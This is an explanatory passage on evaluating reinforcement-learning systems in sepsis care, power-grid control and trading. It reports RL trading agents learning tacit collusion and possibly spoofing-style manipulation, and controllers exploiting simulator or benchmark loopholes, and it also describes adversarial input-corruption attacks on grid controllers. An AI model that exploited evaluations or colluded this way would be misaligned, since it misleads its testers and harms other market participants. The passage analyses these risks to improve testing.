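The first, XP1, used shadow mode, so the doctors treating the patients did not see the system's output. The UK Health Research Authority's official summary, *AI Clinician XP1*, records an ethics committee's opinion in January 2022. The plan was to test the software in simulations and then in two National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals. The registration gave an estimated enrolment of 15 patients, with senior intensive-care doctors as evaluators.

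Off-duty doctors reviewed batches of patient data with the names removed, according to the team's later description in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. The team aimed to connect the software to live hospital records and to check its safety on present-day British patients, who may differ a good deal from people treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012.

Shadow mode is a good way to find missing measurements, wrong units, slow responses and recommendations that experienced doctors consider dangerous, and it exposes patients to almost no risk. But when a policy makes a series of decisions, testers never see the conditions that its own advice would produce. This limitation doesn't apply to software that reads a single scan. If the system recommends more vasopressor at 8:00 and the doctor gives less, the patient's condition at 12:00 reflects the doctor's choice, and the system bases its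 next recommendation on that condition.

The sample was also very small. If none of 15 patients received a dangerous recommendation, the true share could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

XP2 would run the system in real time on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive-care units across two trusts, with 64 participants, including patients and doctors. It would exclude patients for whom doctors had already ruled out vasopressors. This sensible exclusion would keep many of the comfort-care cases out of the study, but it would not change the training data.

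The doctors in XP2 would say whether each suggested dose seemed appropriate, too high or too low, and whether they would change their own prescription because of it. According to Syfrah's *NCT05748301* (2023), another copy of the registration, they would also say whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. That last question separates doses a doctor merely wouldn't have chosen from doses the doctor considers unsafe. The study would also record technical failures, missing data, deaths, and organ function for up to 48 hours. It has no randomised comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the advice improved survival.

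The registration was last updated in February 2023 and lists XP2 as not yet enrolling. Neither study appears to have published results by early December 2026.

The team describes XP2 as preparation for a large randomised trial in several hospitals. If the AI Clinician reduced mortality from 22.5% to 20.25%, the trial would need about 5,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. If doctors followed the system's advice only part of the time and the reduction was half as large, the trial would need about 21,000 in each group.

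## Reinforcement learning for relieving overloaded power lines

The AI Clinician's developers had to judge their policy from old records because they could not try it on patients. Engineers who train policies for power grids can use a simulator instead, because the equations for how electricity flows through a network are well known. However, it is hard to know how much of a policy's simulated performance will carry over to a real grid.

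### The control-room problem

Power lines heat up as they carry more current, so each line has a limit. The loading of line ℓ is its current divided by that limit:

ρ_ℓ = |I_ℓ| / Ī_ℓ.

A loading of 1.04 is an overload of 4%. If the overload lasts, protective equipment disconnects the line and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. A chain of such failures can black out a region.

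Suppose a town draws 156 MW through two lines, A and B, that can each carry 100 MW. Electricity divides between the lines according to their electrical properties, and A carries two-thirds of it, or 104 MW, so A is overloaded. The operator could redispatch generators, for instance by paying a power station inside the town to produce more. If a wind farm were causing the overload, the operator could curtail its output.

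The operator can also change the connections inside the town's substation, which has two busbars, the metal conductors that join lines and customers. If line A and 80 MW of customer demand are on one busbar, and line B and the remaining 76 MW are on the other, the loadings fall to 80% and 76% without any change in generation or demand. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) point out in *Power Grid Topology Control* that reconnection uses circuit breakers that grids already have, whereas changing generation or demand often means paying someone.

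An action can remove an overload and still be unacceptable, because operators also follow the N-1 rule, under which the grid must survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. The town's supply fails this test both before the reconnection, when losing either line would put all 156 MW on the other, and after it, when losing A would cut off customers using 80 MW.

The number of possible reconnections grows very quickly with the number of connections and substations. A substation with ten connections can divide them between two busbars in 512 ways, not counting mirror images, so two such substations have 262,144 combinations. On a small test grid with 14 substations, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, counted 405 single actions, or 203 without mirror images. Trying every sequence of three of those 203 actions would take 8.4 million simulations,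 or 23 hours of computing at a hundredth of a second each.

Conventional optimisation can coordinate these choices but may be too slow to rerun whenever an operator needs a quick answer, according to *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026). RL moves most of the computing to the training stage, so the trained policy can propose an action almost at once.

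### Training and testing in Grid2Op

Most of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the policy receives data such as line loadings, generation, demand and the current connections, then chooses an action. The simulator calculates the new flows and returns a reward. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) describes the main rules. A line disconnects if its loading stays above 100% for three consecutive steps. The run ends early if a customer or generator loses its connection, if the grid splits into islands, or if the flow equations have no solution.

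Zetto and colleagues ran several policies on the 14-substation grid for up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks. A policy that did nothing lasted 847 steps on average, about three days. The best version of PPO, a common RL method that reacts to the current state without looking ahead, lasted 7,403 steps (91.8% of the maximum). A policy inspired by the game-playing program AlphaZero, which simulates sequences of actions before choosing one, lasted 7,937 steps (98.4%). The figures for PPO and the AlphaZero-inspired policy average the best result from each of four training runs, so they are slightly optimistic.

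The AlphaZero-style policy did best with the simplest reward, which counted only survival. With a reward that combined several objectives, it lasted 4,484 steps. A survival reward is easy for an examiner to understand, but it does not penalize needless switching.

A high score can also depend on a peculiarity of the simulator. In November 2026, Krame Kadurha and colleagues reported on a controller for a 118-substation grid that completed 189 of 208 test scenarios. It chooses actions by optimisation and short simulations, without a learned policy. The benchmark's simulated attacker disconnects lines only in regions where every line on its target list is in service. The controller therefore keeps one of those lines switched off in each region, which prevents some attacks from starting, but a storm could disconnect lines whether or not the others were in service.

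People, not a training algorithm, found this loophole, and the paper discloses it. But an examiner who saw only the 91% completion rate would not know about it. Rerunning the scenarios with an attacker that ignores the rule would show how much of the score depends on it.

### Corrupting what the controller sees

In real control rooms, some measurements are also missing or wrong. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested a controller by using three programs, called perturbation agents, to corrupt its inputs while leaving the simulated grid unchanged.

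- The random agent imitates faulty equipment. At each step it adds a new fault with probability p, which either sets one reading to zero or multiplies it by a random factor. Faults last six steps on average, so about one reading is wrong at any time when p is 20%, and about six when p is 100%.
- The gradient agent changes readings by up to 10%, a size that earlier research suggests grid operators' error checks can miss. It raises and lowers each reading slightly to see how the controller's preference for its best action changes, then shifts the readings in the directions that weaken that preference.
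- The learned attacker uses RL to find out when and how to interfere. It can set up to three readings to zero or a very large number, or make changes of up to 10% that steer the controller towards a particular action.

Robustness is the controller's ability to keep performing while its inputs are wrong. Let R_k be the reward at step k, with the superscript u for clean inputs and p for corrupted ones. The main measures are

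reward lost = Σ R_k^u − Σ R_k^p,

actions changed = the number of steps at which a_k^p ≠ a_k^u,

reward per action = Σ R_k / (number of steps at which the controller does something),

and survival time, the number of steps before the grid fails. A similarity score between 0 and 1 measures how far a changed action differs from the original. It averages the overlap in the substations affected and the overlap in the individual changes. If two actions affect the same substation and make two changes each, with one in common, the overlaps are 1 and 0.5 and the score is 0.75.

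Resilience is the ability to recover. If the corruption starts at step t₀, the reward reaches its lowest point at t_min, and it then reaches its highest later point at t_max, then

degradation time = t_min − t₀ and restoration time = t_max − t_min.

In one run with the gradient agent, the reward fell for about 190 steps (16 hours) and recovered over the next 110 (9 hours). Tjhay and colleagues also add up the differences between the two reward curves to measure the total reward the controller lost.

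The controller, an RL policy called the curriculum agent, first learns to imitate good actions and then improves by trial and reward. It ran on the 14-substation grid, and the results are averages over 35 runs. With random faults at p = 20%, it survived about 95% as long as it did with clean inputs. For example, a run that would have lasted 1,000 steps would last about 950, and the blackout would come about four hours earlier.

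Reward and survival time stayed above 90% in most of the random and gradient tests. The learned attacker pushed both below 30%.

| Source of corruption | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions | Degradation time (steps) | Restoration time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, p = 20% | 6.1 | 0.005 | 479 | 527 |
| Random, p = 100% | 33.7 | 0.004 | 431 | 405 |
| Gradient | 1.7 | 0.240 | 476 | 467 |
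| Learned attacker | 53.4 | 0.025 | 424 | 518 |

The learned attacker changed only about 1.6 times as many actions as the heaviest random faults but did far more damage. The timing of the controller's errors seems to matter more than their number, so a controller that passes a test with random noise may still be fragile. Some of this weakness may be easy to fix, because an ordinary data check should catch a reading that suddenly becomes enormous.

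The resilience figures are harder to interpret because degradation time was shortest under the learned attacker, which makes the controller look better even though it performed worst in that test. This is probably in part because early blackouts left less time for the reward to decline. An examiner should therefore read the recovery times only alongside survival.

The robustness scores also need to be read alongside a measure of basic competence. A policy that always does nothing ignores its inputs, so corrupting them doesn't change its actions, and its relative survival time is 100%. Yet Zetto and colleagues found that this policy lasts only about three days out of 28 on the same small grid.

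The study compares ways of corrupting inputs, but it tests only one controller, so it can't show which type of controller is most robust. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but Tjhay and colleagues note that it gives no detailed method for assessing robustness. They don't set thresholds for certification either, leaving that to future work with decision-makers.

### Checking each action before it takes effect

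Engineers can also place a physics-based check, called a shield, between the policy and the grid. A load-flow calculation takes the power entering and leaving each substation, together with the connections and the lines' electrical properties, and works out how much each line will carry. The shield runs this calculation for every action the policy proposes. If s is the present state, a the proposed action and ρ̂_ℓ the predicted loading of line ℓ, the shield allows the action only if

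max over all lines ℓ of ρ̂_ℓ(s, a) ≤ ρ_max.

Otherwise it substitutes a fallback, usually to do nothing. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, sets ρ_max at 0.98. (The term varies. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reserves "shielding" for rules computed before training, and calls a correction to a proposed action a "safety layer".)

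A stricter check also applies the N-1 rule. Engineers can estimate the flow on line ℓ after the loss of line e as

f_ℓ + L_{ℓ,e} × f_e,

where f is the present flow and L_{ℓ,e} is the share of e's flow that would move to ℓ. If ℓ carries 70 MW, e carries 50 MW and the share is 0.4, losing e would raise the flow on ℓ to 90 MW. An action that leads to this state fails the check if ℓ can carry only 85 MW. The formula ignores some electrical effects, so Krame Kadurha and colleagues use it to find promising actions and then test those with a full calculation.

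Hassouna and colleagues built an N-1 check into one version of their controller for a 118-substation grid. For each of its ten best candidate actions, the controller simulates losing each line in turn, which takes about 1,860 calculations per decision. It skips one line because earlier work had found that losing it always starts a cascade. If every candidate fails the check, the controller chooses the one that works best without any simulated line loss. It therefore prefers actions that satisfy the N-1 rule but doesn't guarantee them.

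A shield guarantees that no action it approves will overload a line in the next step, provided that the measurements, forecast and grid model are right and nothing else fails in the meantime. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the policy was trained, so an examiner can check the shield without understanding the policy's neural network.

### What the shield cannot guarantee

Doing nothing may not be a safe fallback, because a line already at 105% can stay there until it disconnects. In Malik's tests with forced line outages, an ordinary RL policy lasted 50 of 200 steps on average, and adding a shield raised this to 158. But the highest loading still averaged 114% with the shield, well above the limit it was supposed to enforce. A version with a different policy structure lasted all 200 steps with a highest loading of 85%, and its shield rarely intervened. These averages come from only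 20 runs of at most 17 hours each. On a larger grid, the ordinary policy survived every step even without a shield, so that test provides little evidence of the shield's value.

The shield also depends on its model of the grid. If the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5%, a line with a predicted loading of 0.97 has about a 27% chance of a true loading above 1. At a predicted 0.90, the chance is about 1%. A lower limit therefore protects against model error, but it also blocks useful actions. Before any policy acts on the real grid, an operator can record how far predicted flows differ from measured ones and use those differences to choose the margin.

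*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference a wrong model can make. Its RL controller, which has no shield, curtails solar panels, car chargers and heat pumps on a local network, using measurements from 10% of the connection points. The network's layout is real, but the operating conditions are simulated.

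With an accurate model, the controller reduced the total size of limit violations by 98.9%, and realistic measurement noise barely changed this. Training the controller on a model with errors of about 5% in the lines' electrical properties lowered the reduction to 79.6% and raised the number of cases with a remaining violation from 60 to 301. Without any intervention, 726 cases had a violation.

Model errors can do more harm than noise because a wrong line property can bias the controller's decisions in the same direction every time, while noise changes from one reading to the next. In this study, the faulty model made voltages appear safer than they were, so the controller curtailed too little. The program that detects violations also missed 9.2% of them, up from 0.3%.

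A one-step check can miss dangers that take longer to develop. In the benchmark that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used, an operator who has just reconnected a substation must wait three steps before changing it again. Suppose a reconnection at 6 p.m. keeps every line below 95%, but rising demand soon overloads another line that only the same substation could relieve. The reconnection correctly passed the shield's check, but the overloaded line may disconnect before the operator can change the substation again.

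Looking further ahead reduces this problem but requires more computation and better forecasts. Krame Kadurha and colleagues simulate ten minutes ahead, without allowing for further random outages in that time. The AlphaZero-style policy can explore longer sequences, but its training took about 40 million steps, compared with roughly 100,000 for the best PPO policy.

A shield that receives the same false readings as the policy may approve an action for the wrong reason, so it needs measurements from a separately checked source. In addition, an ordinary load-flow calculation describes the grid only after it has settled. Han and colleagues treat the moments after a disturbance as a separate control problem, in which the grid can become unstable even if the final flows would be acceptable.

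### AI4REALNET and imitation learning

AI4REALNET is an EU research project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic control, running from October 2023 to March 2027. It covers three arrangements: full human control with AI assistance, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by AI. Its official progress report, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, states that the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios by September 2025, and that an imitation-learning agent outperformed deep RL baselines.

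Hassouna and colleagues give the details. They began with a simple "expert" program that acts whenever a line's loading passes 90%. It simulates each of 2,030 possible reconnections one step ahead and picks the one with the lowest maximum loading. Ordinary imitation learning would train a neural network to copy only that choice. The researchers instead gave each action a weight in proportion to

exp[(1 − ρ_max) / 0.01],

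where ρ_max is the maximum loading after the action, and scaled the weights to add up to 1. If three actions lead to loadings of 0.85, 0.86 and 0.95, their weights are about 73%, 27% and almost zero. The network therefore learns that the second action is nearly as good as the first. In use, it ranks the actions, and software simulates them in that order until one brings every loading below 90%. If none does, the controller does nothing.

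The test used 52 scenarios, each a week long, on the 118-substation grid. Doing nothing scores 0, completing every scenario scores 80, and a controller that also keeps costs low can score up to 100.

| Controller | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Expert program | 37.91 |
| Best RL agent | 41.81 |
| Imitation agent | 43.84 |
| Imitation agent with N-1 check | 44.43 |

The imitation agent clearly beat the expert program it learned from. Hassouna and colleagues suggest that the agent learned which actions tend to work across many situations, while the expert bases its choices only on the current one. The imitation agent's lead over the best RL agent is less certain. Each controller had 20 sets of runs with different random seeds, and the two-point difference falls just short of statistical significance on a standard test (p ≈ 0.06). The version with the N-1 check has a clearer lead (p ≈ 0.01).

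Imitation has an advantage here because the simulator can show the immediate effect of every action, whereas an RL system has to infer from later rewards which of its actions helped. But the result doesn't show that imitation is better than RL in general, because the experiment did not include an AlphaZero-style policy, and one won the 2022 competition on this grid.

None of these controllers is close to running the simulated grid alone. Even the best one survived a median of 1,299 of 2,016 steps, or four and a half days out of seven. The progress report says the imitation agent ensures "explainability and safety", but the experiment measured scores and survival times, not whether operators understood the advice.

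### From simulation to the control room

The results for the RL controllers described above come from simulation. Some AI tools already advise operators, which is a more modest use than autonomous control. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, identify GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It uses optimisation rather than RL to find several options, and shows operators the evidence for and against each so that they don't simply accept or reject one recommendation.

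AINETUS, the open-source successor to AI4REALNET, includes RL agents and is also designed to give advice. LF Energy, which hosts open-source energy software, lists the project at the "sandbox" stage on its page *AINETUS*. Contributors include the French grid operator RTE and the Dutch-German operator TenneT. Bessa's February 2026 presentation, also titled *AINETUS*, lists tools that predict when an AI agent will fail and describes a plan to bring the components together on a virtual machine at RTE in April. This would be a test installation and would not control the French grid. As of early December 2026, no transmission operator appears to let an RL policy reconnect its grid without human approval.

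An operator can reject a bad recommendation from an advisory tool only if there is time to examine it. When a line will disconnect after 15 minutes of overload, the operator may have to decide quickly. Tests of these tools should therefore put operators under time pressure and include some deliberately bad recommendations to measure how many they catch.

In the US, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, published a white paper on AI in grid operations in 2024. The paper is not binding, and a year later *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), still found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector. The laboratory analyses AI by the consequences of failure and suggests that autonomous actions with serious consequences may need fallback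 and manual modes, while energy reports for customers can be more automated.

Language models are entering control rooms in a different role, as assistants that explain alarms and data. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body, demonstrated one called aLLarMa in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). Operators can ask it in plain English which alarms matter most, and a recent update adds basic suggested actions. In Germany, Fraunhofer's GridCompanion helps control-room staff with analysis but does not intervene in the grid, according to VDE (2026).

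EPRI keeps operational data separate from aLLarMa's language model and says that its safeguards "eliminate hallucinations". Separation can stop the model from altering the data, but the model could still misread a question or misdescribe a correct result. A grid operator would need to test aLLarMa much as a bank tests its assistant, with real alarm records and experts who know which alarms an answer must include.

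## Trading algorithms that learn by reinforcement

At least one large bank has used RL in live markets since 2020 to carry out clients' large orders. It does so even though trading firms have no equations for how other traders will react to an order that are comparable to the ones engineers use to calculate how electricity will flow after a change to the grid.

### Executing a large order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares priced at $50. Only some owners will sell at that price, so a large order uses up the cheapest offers and moves on to more expensive ones, an effect traders call market impact. If an order of q thousand shares raises the average price paid by 0.2q cents, buying everything at once costs an extra 20 cents a share, or $20,000. Ten orders of 10,000 shares cost an extra 2 cents a share, or $2,000 in all, provided the price recovers between orders. But the price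 could rise by 50 cents for unrelated reasons while the fund is still buying.

In the RL version of this task, the state includes the shares left to buy, the time left, and market data such as the prices and quantities on offer. The action is to place an order of a given size and price, or to wait. The reward is minus the extra cost compared with the arrival price, the market price when the client's order came in. If the arrival price was $50 and the policy buys 10,000 shares at $50.03, the reward is −$300. Without discounting, the rewards add up to minus the total extra cost, or slippage.

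This reward matches the client's aim unusually well, but it can still favour market manipulation. If the designers also let the policy place sell orders, it could learn to push the price down just before it buys by placing large sell orders and cancelling them before anyone trades against them.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which regulates EU financial markets, has noted that AI can help execution algorithms limit market impact, according to The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders*. The best-documented RL example is Royal Bank of Canada's (RBC) Aiden, a platform based on deep RL (RL with neural networks), according to the bank's launch announcement in Markets Media's *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform* (2020). RBC Capital Markets' *Award highlights innovative, collaborative approach to deliver a real-world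 AI solution* explains that Aiden's first algorithm was for US and Canadian shares and used the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). A second algorithm, Aiden Arrival, tries to reduce slippage from the arrival price and uses more than 300 data inputs, according to Finextra's *RBC Capital Markets unveils algo for AI-based e-trading platform*.

RBC has disclosed the aims, the general method and the number of inputs, but it does not appear to have published the reward, the test results or the size of the savings. It is also unclear how much Aiden changes while it trades, which matters a great deal for testing. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, a page from the bank's AI research centre, describes a system that learns from its experiences in the market and adjusts to changing conditions in real time. This could mean that the policy changes during trading, or that engineers retrain it between releases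 and a fixed policy responds to new data.

### Why tests on past prices flatter a strategy

One way to test an execution policy is to replay recorded prices and calculate what the policy would have paid, but this ignores how its own orders would have moved those prices. In the replay, buying all 100,000 shares at once appears to have no impact, although in a real market it would cost an extra $20,000. A policy trained on such a replay will learn to place huge orders whenever the price looks low, and more training will make it better at exploiting the error.

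Some price impact also lasts, because other traders notice that a large buyer is active, and a simple replay leaves this out too. If each of the ten 10,000-share orders raises all later prices by 1 cent, the orders cost an average of 4.5 cents more per share, or $4,500 in total.

A firm can add estimated impact to the replay, or train the policy in a simulator with artificial traders who respond to it. The result then depends on how realistic those responses are. The firm can estimate them from its own past orders, but as with sepsis, off-policy evaluation is difficult because the records contain little information about actions that nobody took. Small live trades don't solve the problem either, because by the formula above, an order of 100 shares raises the price paid by 0.02 cents, which the firm could hardly distinguish from ordinary price changes.

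Developers can also fool themselves by testing many strategies and keeping the best. Suppose a bank back-tests 100 new policies, none of which is really any better than its present algorithm. Each test covers 250 trading days, and the daily saving varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the amount traded. The average saving over the whole test then has a standard deviation of

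10 / √250 ≈ 0.63 basis points.

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best policy will therefore appear to save about 1.6 basis points, or $1.6 million on $10 billion of trades a year, but the expected real saving is zero.

If some policies really are better than others, choosing the one with the best result helps, but that result still overstates the saving. If the true savings vary between policies with a standard deviation of 0.3 basis points, the best of the 100 will show a saving of about 1.8 basis points. On average, only 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.63²), or about 18%, of that is real, so the true saving is about 0.3 basis points.

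Trading costs are so noisy that luck can easily outweigh the real differences between strategies, so reusing a test set could do more harm here than in the Kaggle competitions, where it did little. RL also makes it hard to count the strategies tried, since every change of reward, network or random seed produces a new policy. Many of these policies will behave alike, which somewhat reduces the inflation in the best one's test result. A bank should still record every policy it tries and reserve data from a recent period for a single test of the final choice.

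### The EU's testing rules

The main EU requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. ESMA (2026) defines an algorithm as computerised instructions or rules that autonomously determine at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. An RL execution policy clearly fits this definition, but it is doubtful whether a policy that outputs actions counts as a model under the US model-risk guidance.

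| Requirement | What the firm must do | If the policy keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test environment | Check, away from live systems, that the algorithm behaves as intended and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading | The result applies only to the version tested |
| Conformance testing | Check that the algorithm works correctly with the trading venue's systems | Still works if learning can't alter the software that handles orders and data |
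| Controlled deployment | Set limits in advance on instruments, orders, positions and venues | Still works if the policy can't change the limits |
| Annual stress test | Run the systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months | Still tests computing capacity, but not the policy's decisions |
| Kill function | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Still works |
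| Annual self-assessment | Validate the algorithms and controls in a report that senior managers approve | May describe a policy that has since changed |

The firm must also check every order against limits on price, value and volume before the order reaches the market. Like a shield on a power grid, these checks work no matter how the policy learned. They are very good at stopping a mistaken order for a million shares, but they don't stop a policy from trading badly within the limits. The kill function cancels waiting orders but can't reverse completed trades. RTS 6 requires real-time alerts to appear within five seconds, and in that time an algorithm that places 100 orders a second can place 500.

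Continued learning is hardest to reconcile with the approval rules. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each substantial update before the firm deploys it. A policy that changes after every trade can meet this requirement only if the firm treats each change as too small to need authorisation. In a non-binding briefing published in February 2026, ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It also says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining.

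If each nightly update to a trading policy makes its average order 0.5% larger, no single update looks important, but after 250 trading days the orders are about 3.5 times as large (1.005^250 ≈ 3.5). The firm should therefore compare each new policy with the last fully tested version instead of the previous day's. It can run both on the same recorded market situations and require a full test when their actions differ by more than a set amount. More simply, the firm can train the policy away from the market, freeze it, test it and then release it. The policy then adapts more slowly, but the version that trades is the one that was approved.

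ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It notes that the EU AI Act does not currently treat algorithmic trading as high-risk, so RTS 6 remains the main source of testing duties.

In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, but the quality of simulation testing varied. Some firms tested a narrow range of market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's simulations. The FCA required formal attestations from two firms to ensure progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

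The FCA also found that some firms considered conduct risks more thoroughly in post-trade surveillance than in testing. This is a particular problem for RL, because a policy can learn a manipulative strategy in training, before it places any real orders. Developers could check for such a strategy then, for instance by counting how often the policy cancels large orders just before trading in the opposite direction.

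### How learning traders reached collusive profits

RTS 6 makes each firm responsible for testing its own algorithms, but some problems arise only when several algorithms learn in the same market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such a market and found that RL traders earned more than they would in competition, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

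In each period, the traders buy or sell a new asset that expires at the end of the period. The basic version has two RL traders, and both know what the asset will be worth. A "noise trader" buys or sells at random. Other investors ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price falls below the long-run average. A market maker sets the price from the total orders, without knowing who placed them.

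A simple example without random orders shows the incentive to collude. The asset is worth $24 more than average, its price starts at the average, and each unit the RL traders buy raises the price by $1.

| Units bought by A and B | Rise in price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 (competition) | $16 | $64 | $64 |
| 6 and 6 (cartel) | $12 | $72 | $72 |
| 9 and 6 (A takes advantage of B) | $15 | $81 | $54 |

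Under competition, neither trader can earn more by changing only its own order. Both would earn more if each bought six units, but either could then gain at the other's expense by buying nine. Human cartels usually deal with this temptation by communicating and making threats.

The simulated traders use Q-learning, a simple RL method that stores an estimated value for each action in each state. The state consists of the previous asset's price and true value, and the current asset's value. The action is one of 15 order sizes. After each period, the trader updates one estimate:

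Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) Q(s, x) + α [profit + γ max Q(s′, x′)],

where x is the order, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers all possible next orders x′. In the basic version α = 0.01 and γ = 0.95. The traders experiment with random orders often at first and less and less over time. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, and continued each run until no trader's strategy had changed for a million periods.

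They measured collusion as

Δ = (traders' profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit),

so Δ is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In a market with little random trading, the average was about 0.75, with profits about 10% above the competitive level. In the example, a Δ of 0.75 would mean a profit of $70 each instead of $64.

### Retaliation and excessive caution

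When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the traders learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Each placed moderate orders as long as the previous price had moved only moderately. After a strong price movement, which suggested that someone had traded aggressively, both traded aggressively and profits fell.

Dou and colleagues tested for this by adding an unexpected outside order that moved the price against the traders. An outside order equal to about 0.25% of a trader's average order had no effect on what the traders did next. With outside orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both traders became more aggressive in the next period by similar amounts, which indicates a threshold. The retaliation was much weaker in the period after that.

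The traders reached this strategy in stages. Large orders did well early on, when the other trader often acted at random. As the traders experimented less, both placed large orders, and the profits from those orders fell. Through occasional experiments, the traders then learned that small orders earned more after moderate price movements. Once both placed small orders in those states, price movements stayed moderate, which reinforced the pattern.

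This strategy broke down in noisier markets, because the price no longer reliably showed what the other trader had done. But profits stayed above the competitive level for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a large order earns $6 on average and a small one $5. After some bad luck, the trader's estimate for the large order falls to $4, so it switches to small orders. It then rarely tries the large order again, so its estimate stays too low. If good luck had raised the estimate to $8, the trader would have kept placing large orders until the estimate fell back to about $6. Random trading affects large orders more, so the traders become too cautious, which raises both traders' profits.

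As random trading increased, Δ first fell, as long as retaliation sustained the profits. It rose again once excessive caution sustained them instead. Under either mechanism, when there was more collusion, prices reflected the asset's value less accurately and the market was less liquid, so other people's orders moved the price more.

### Why a test of one algorithm misses this

An examiner can't judge trader A's orders without knowing about the other traders. Testing A alone shows moderate orders, no messages to B and no breach of any limit. In the example, A's order is suspicious because A buys six units when a competitive trader would buy eight. But eight is the competitive order only because A has one rival and each unit raises the price by $1. With four rivals, the competitive order would be four units, and six would be aggressive.

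A replay of past prices also hides retaliation, because B's recorded orders can't respond to A. If the examiner changes the previous price and A then trades more aggressively, A may appear to be reacting normally to market data. This reaction sustains collusion only because B has learned to react the same way.

To detect this, testers have to run several trained policies together and compare their profits with a competitive benchmark. They can disturb the price and look for retaliation, or hide past prices from the policies, as Dou and colleagues also did, and see whether the profits change. To look for excessive caution, they can make one trader place larger orders and check whether its profit rises. But a firm doesn't have its rivals' algorithms, so only an exchange or a supervisor could realistically organise such a test.

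### Whether the results apply to real markets

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because, he argues, it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement or intent. This is a fair point about blame, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that competition law focuses on communication or shared intent. But other investors lose the same amount whether or not the traders agreed.

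A more serious objection is that the simulated market is very simple. Real traders rarely know exactly what an asset will be worth, and they use more complicated methods and often replace their algorithms. The simulated traders also needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on their strategies.

Dou and colleagues reply that firms already train RL policies in simulators, where long training is practical. They also report that collusion persisted when the market maker used Q-learning too, and across a broad range of learning and experimentation rates. Giving the traders more information, such as a longer price history, strengthened the price-trigger strategy. These results are good evidence that collusion doesn't depend on one particular choice of settings or on the traders' short memory.

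The simulation results are less convincing for firms that train separately. The simulated traders learned the price-trigger strategy by responding to each other over millions of periods. A policy that a bank trains alone, in its own simulator, may not retaliate the same way when it meets another bank's policy. Excessive caution could arise more easily, because bad luck and too little experimentation are enough to cause it. But a firm has a strong reason to correct it. In the example, a trader that buys nine units instead of six earns $81 instead of $72, though in a noisy market the firm might need a very long test to notice the difference.

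The possible gain from collusion also grows with the number of traders. With the example's pricing rule, a perfect cartel of two earns 12.5% more than two competitors, while a cartel of five earns 80% more than five competitors. But Dou and colleagues found that collusion weakened as the number of traders grew, so the danger is probably greatest in specialised markets where only a few firms trade on the same information. An exchange in such a market could ask those firms to connect their trained policies to a shared simulator before allowing them to trade.

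## AMLAS-RL: building a safety argument for a learned controller

Simulations, shadow trials and stress tests each produce evidence, and someone has to decide whether the combined evidence justifies using a system. An assurance case puts that reasoning in writing so that other people can check it. AMLAS-RL, which researchers at the University of York published in July 2025, is a method for building such a case for a controller trained with reinforcement learning.

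### How an assurance case works

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. The evidence and the open doubt in the outline below are invented.

- Claim: the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- Context: the claim covers one pump design. "Routine use" means use as the user's guide describes, and "adequately safe" means that every risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
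- Argument: the pump is adequately safe if its makers have found all the hazards and controlled each one. Their log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.
- Evidence on low blood sugar: in 5,000 simulated days, the pump never exceeded the prescribed dose.
- Open doubt: every simulated patient had a working glucose sensor.

A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a pump that delivered a double dose. An undercutting objection is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For instance, if the simulations ran last year's software, we can no longer conclude from them that the current pump is safe, though it may be.

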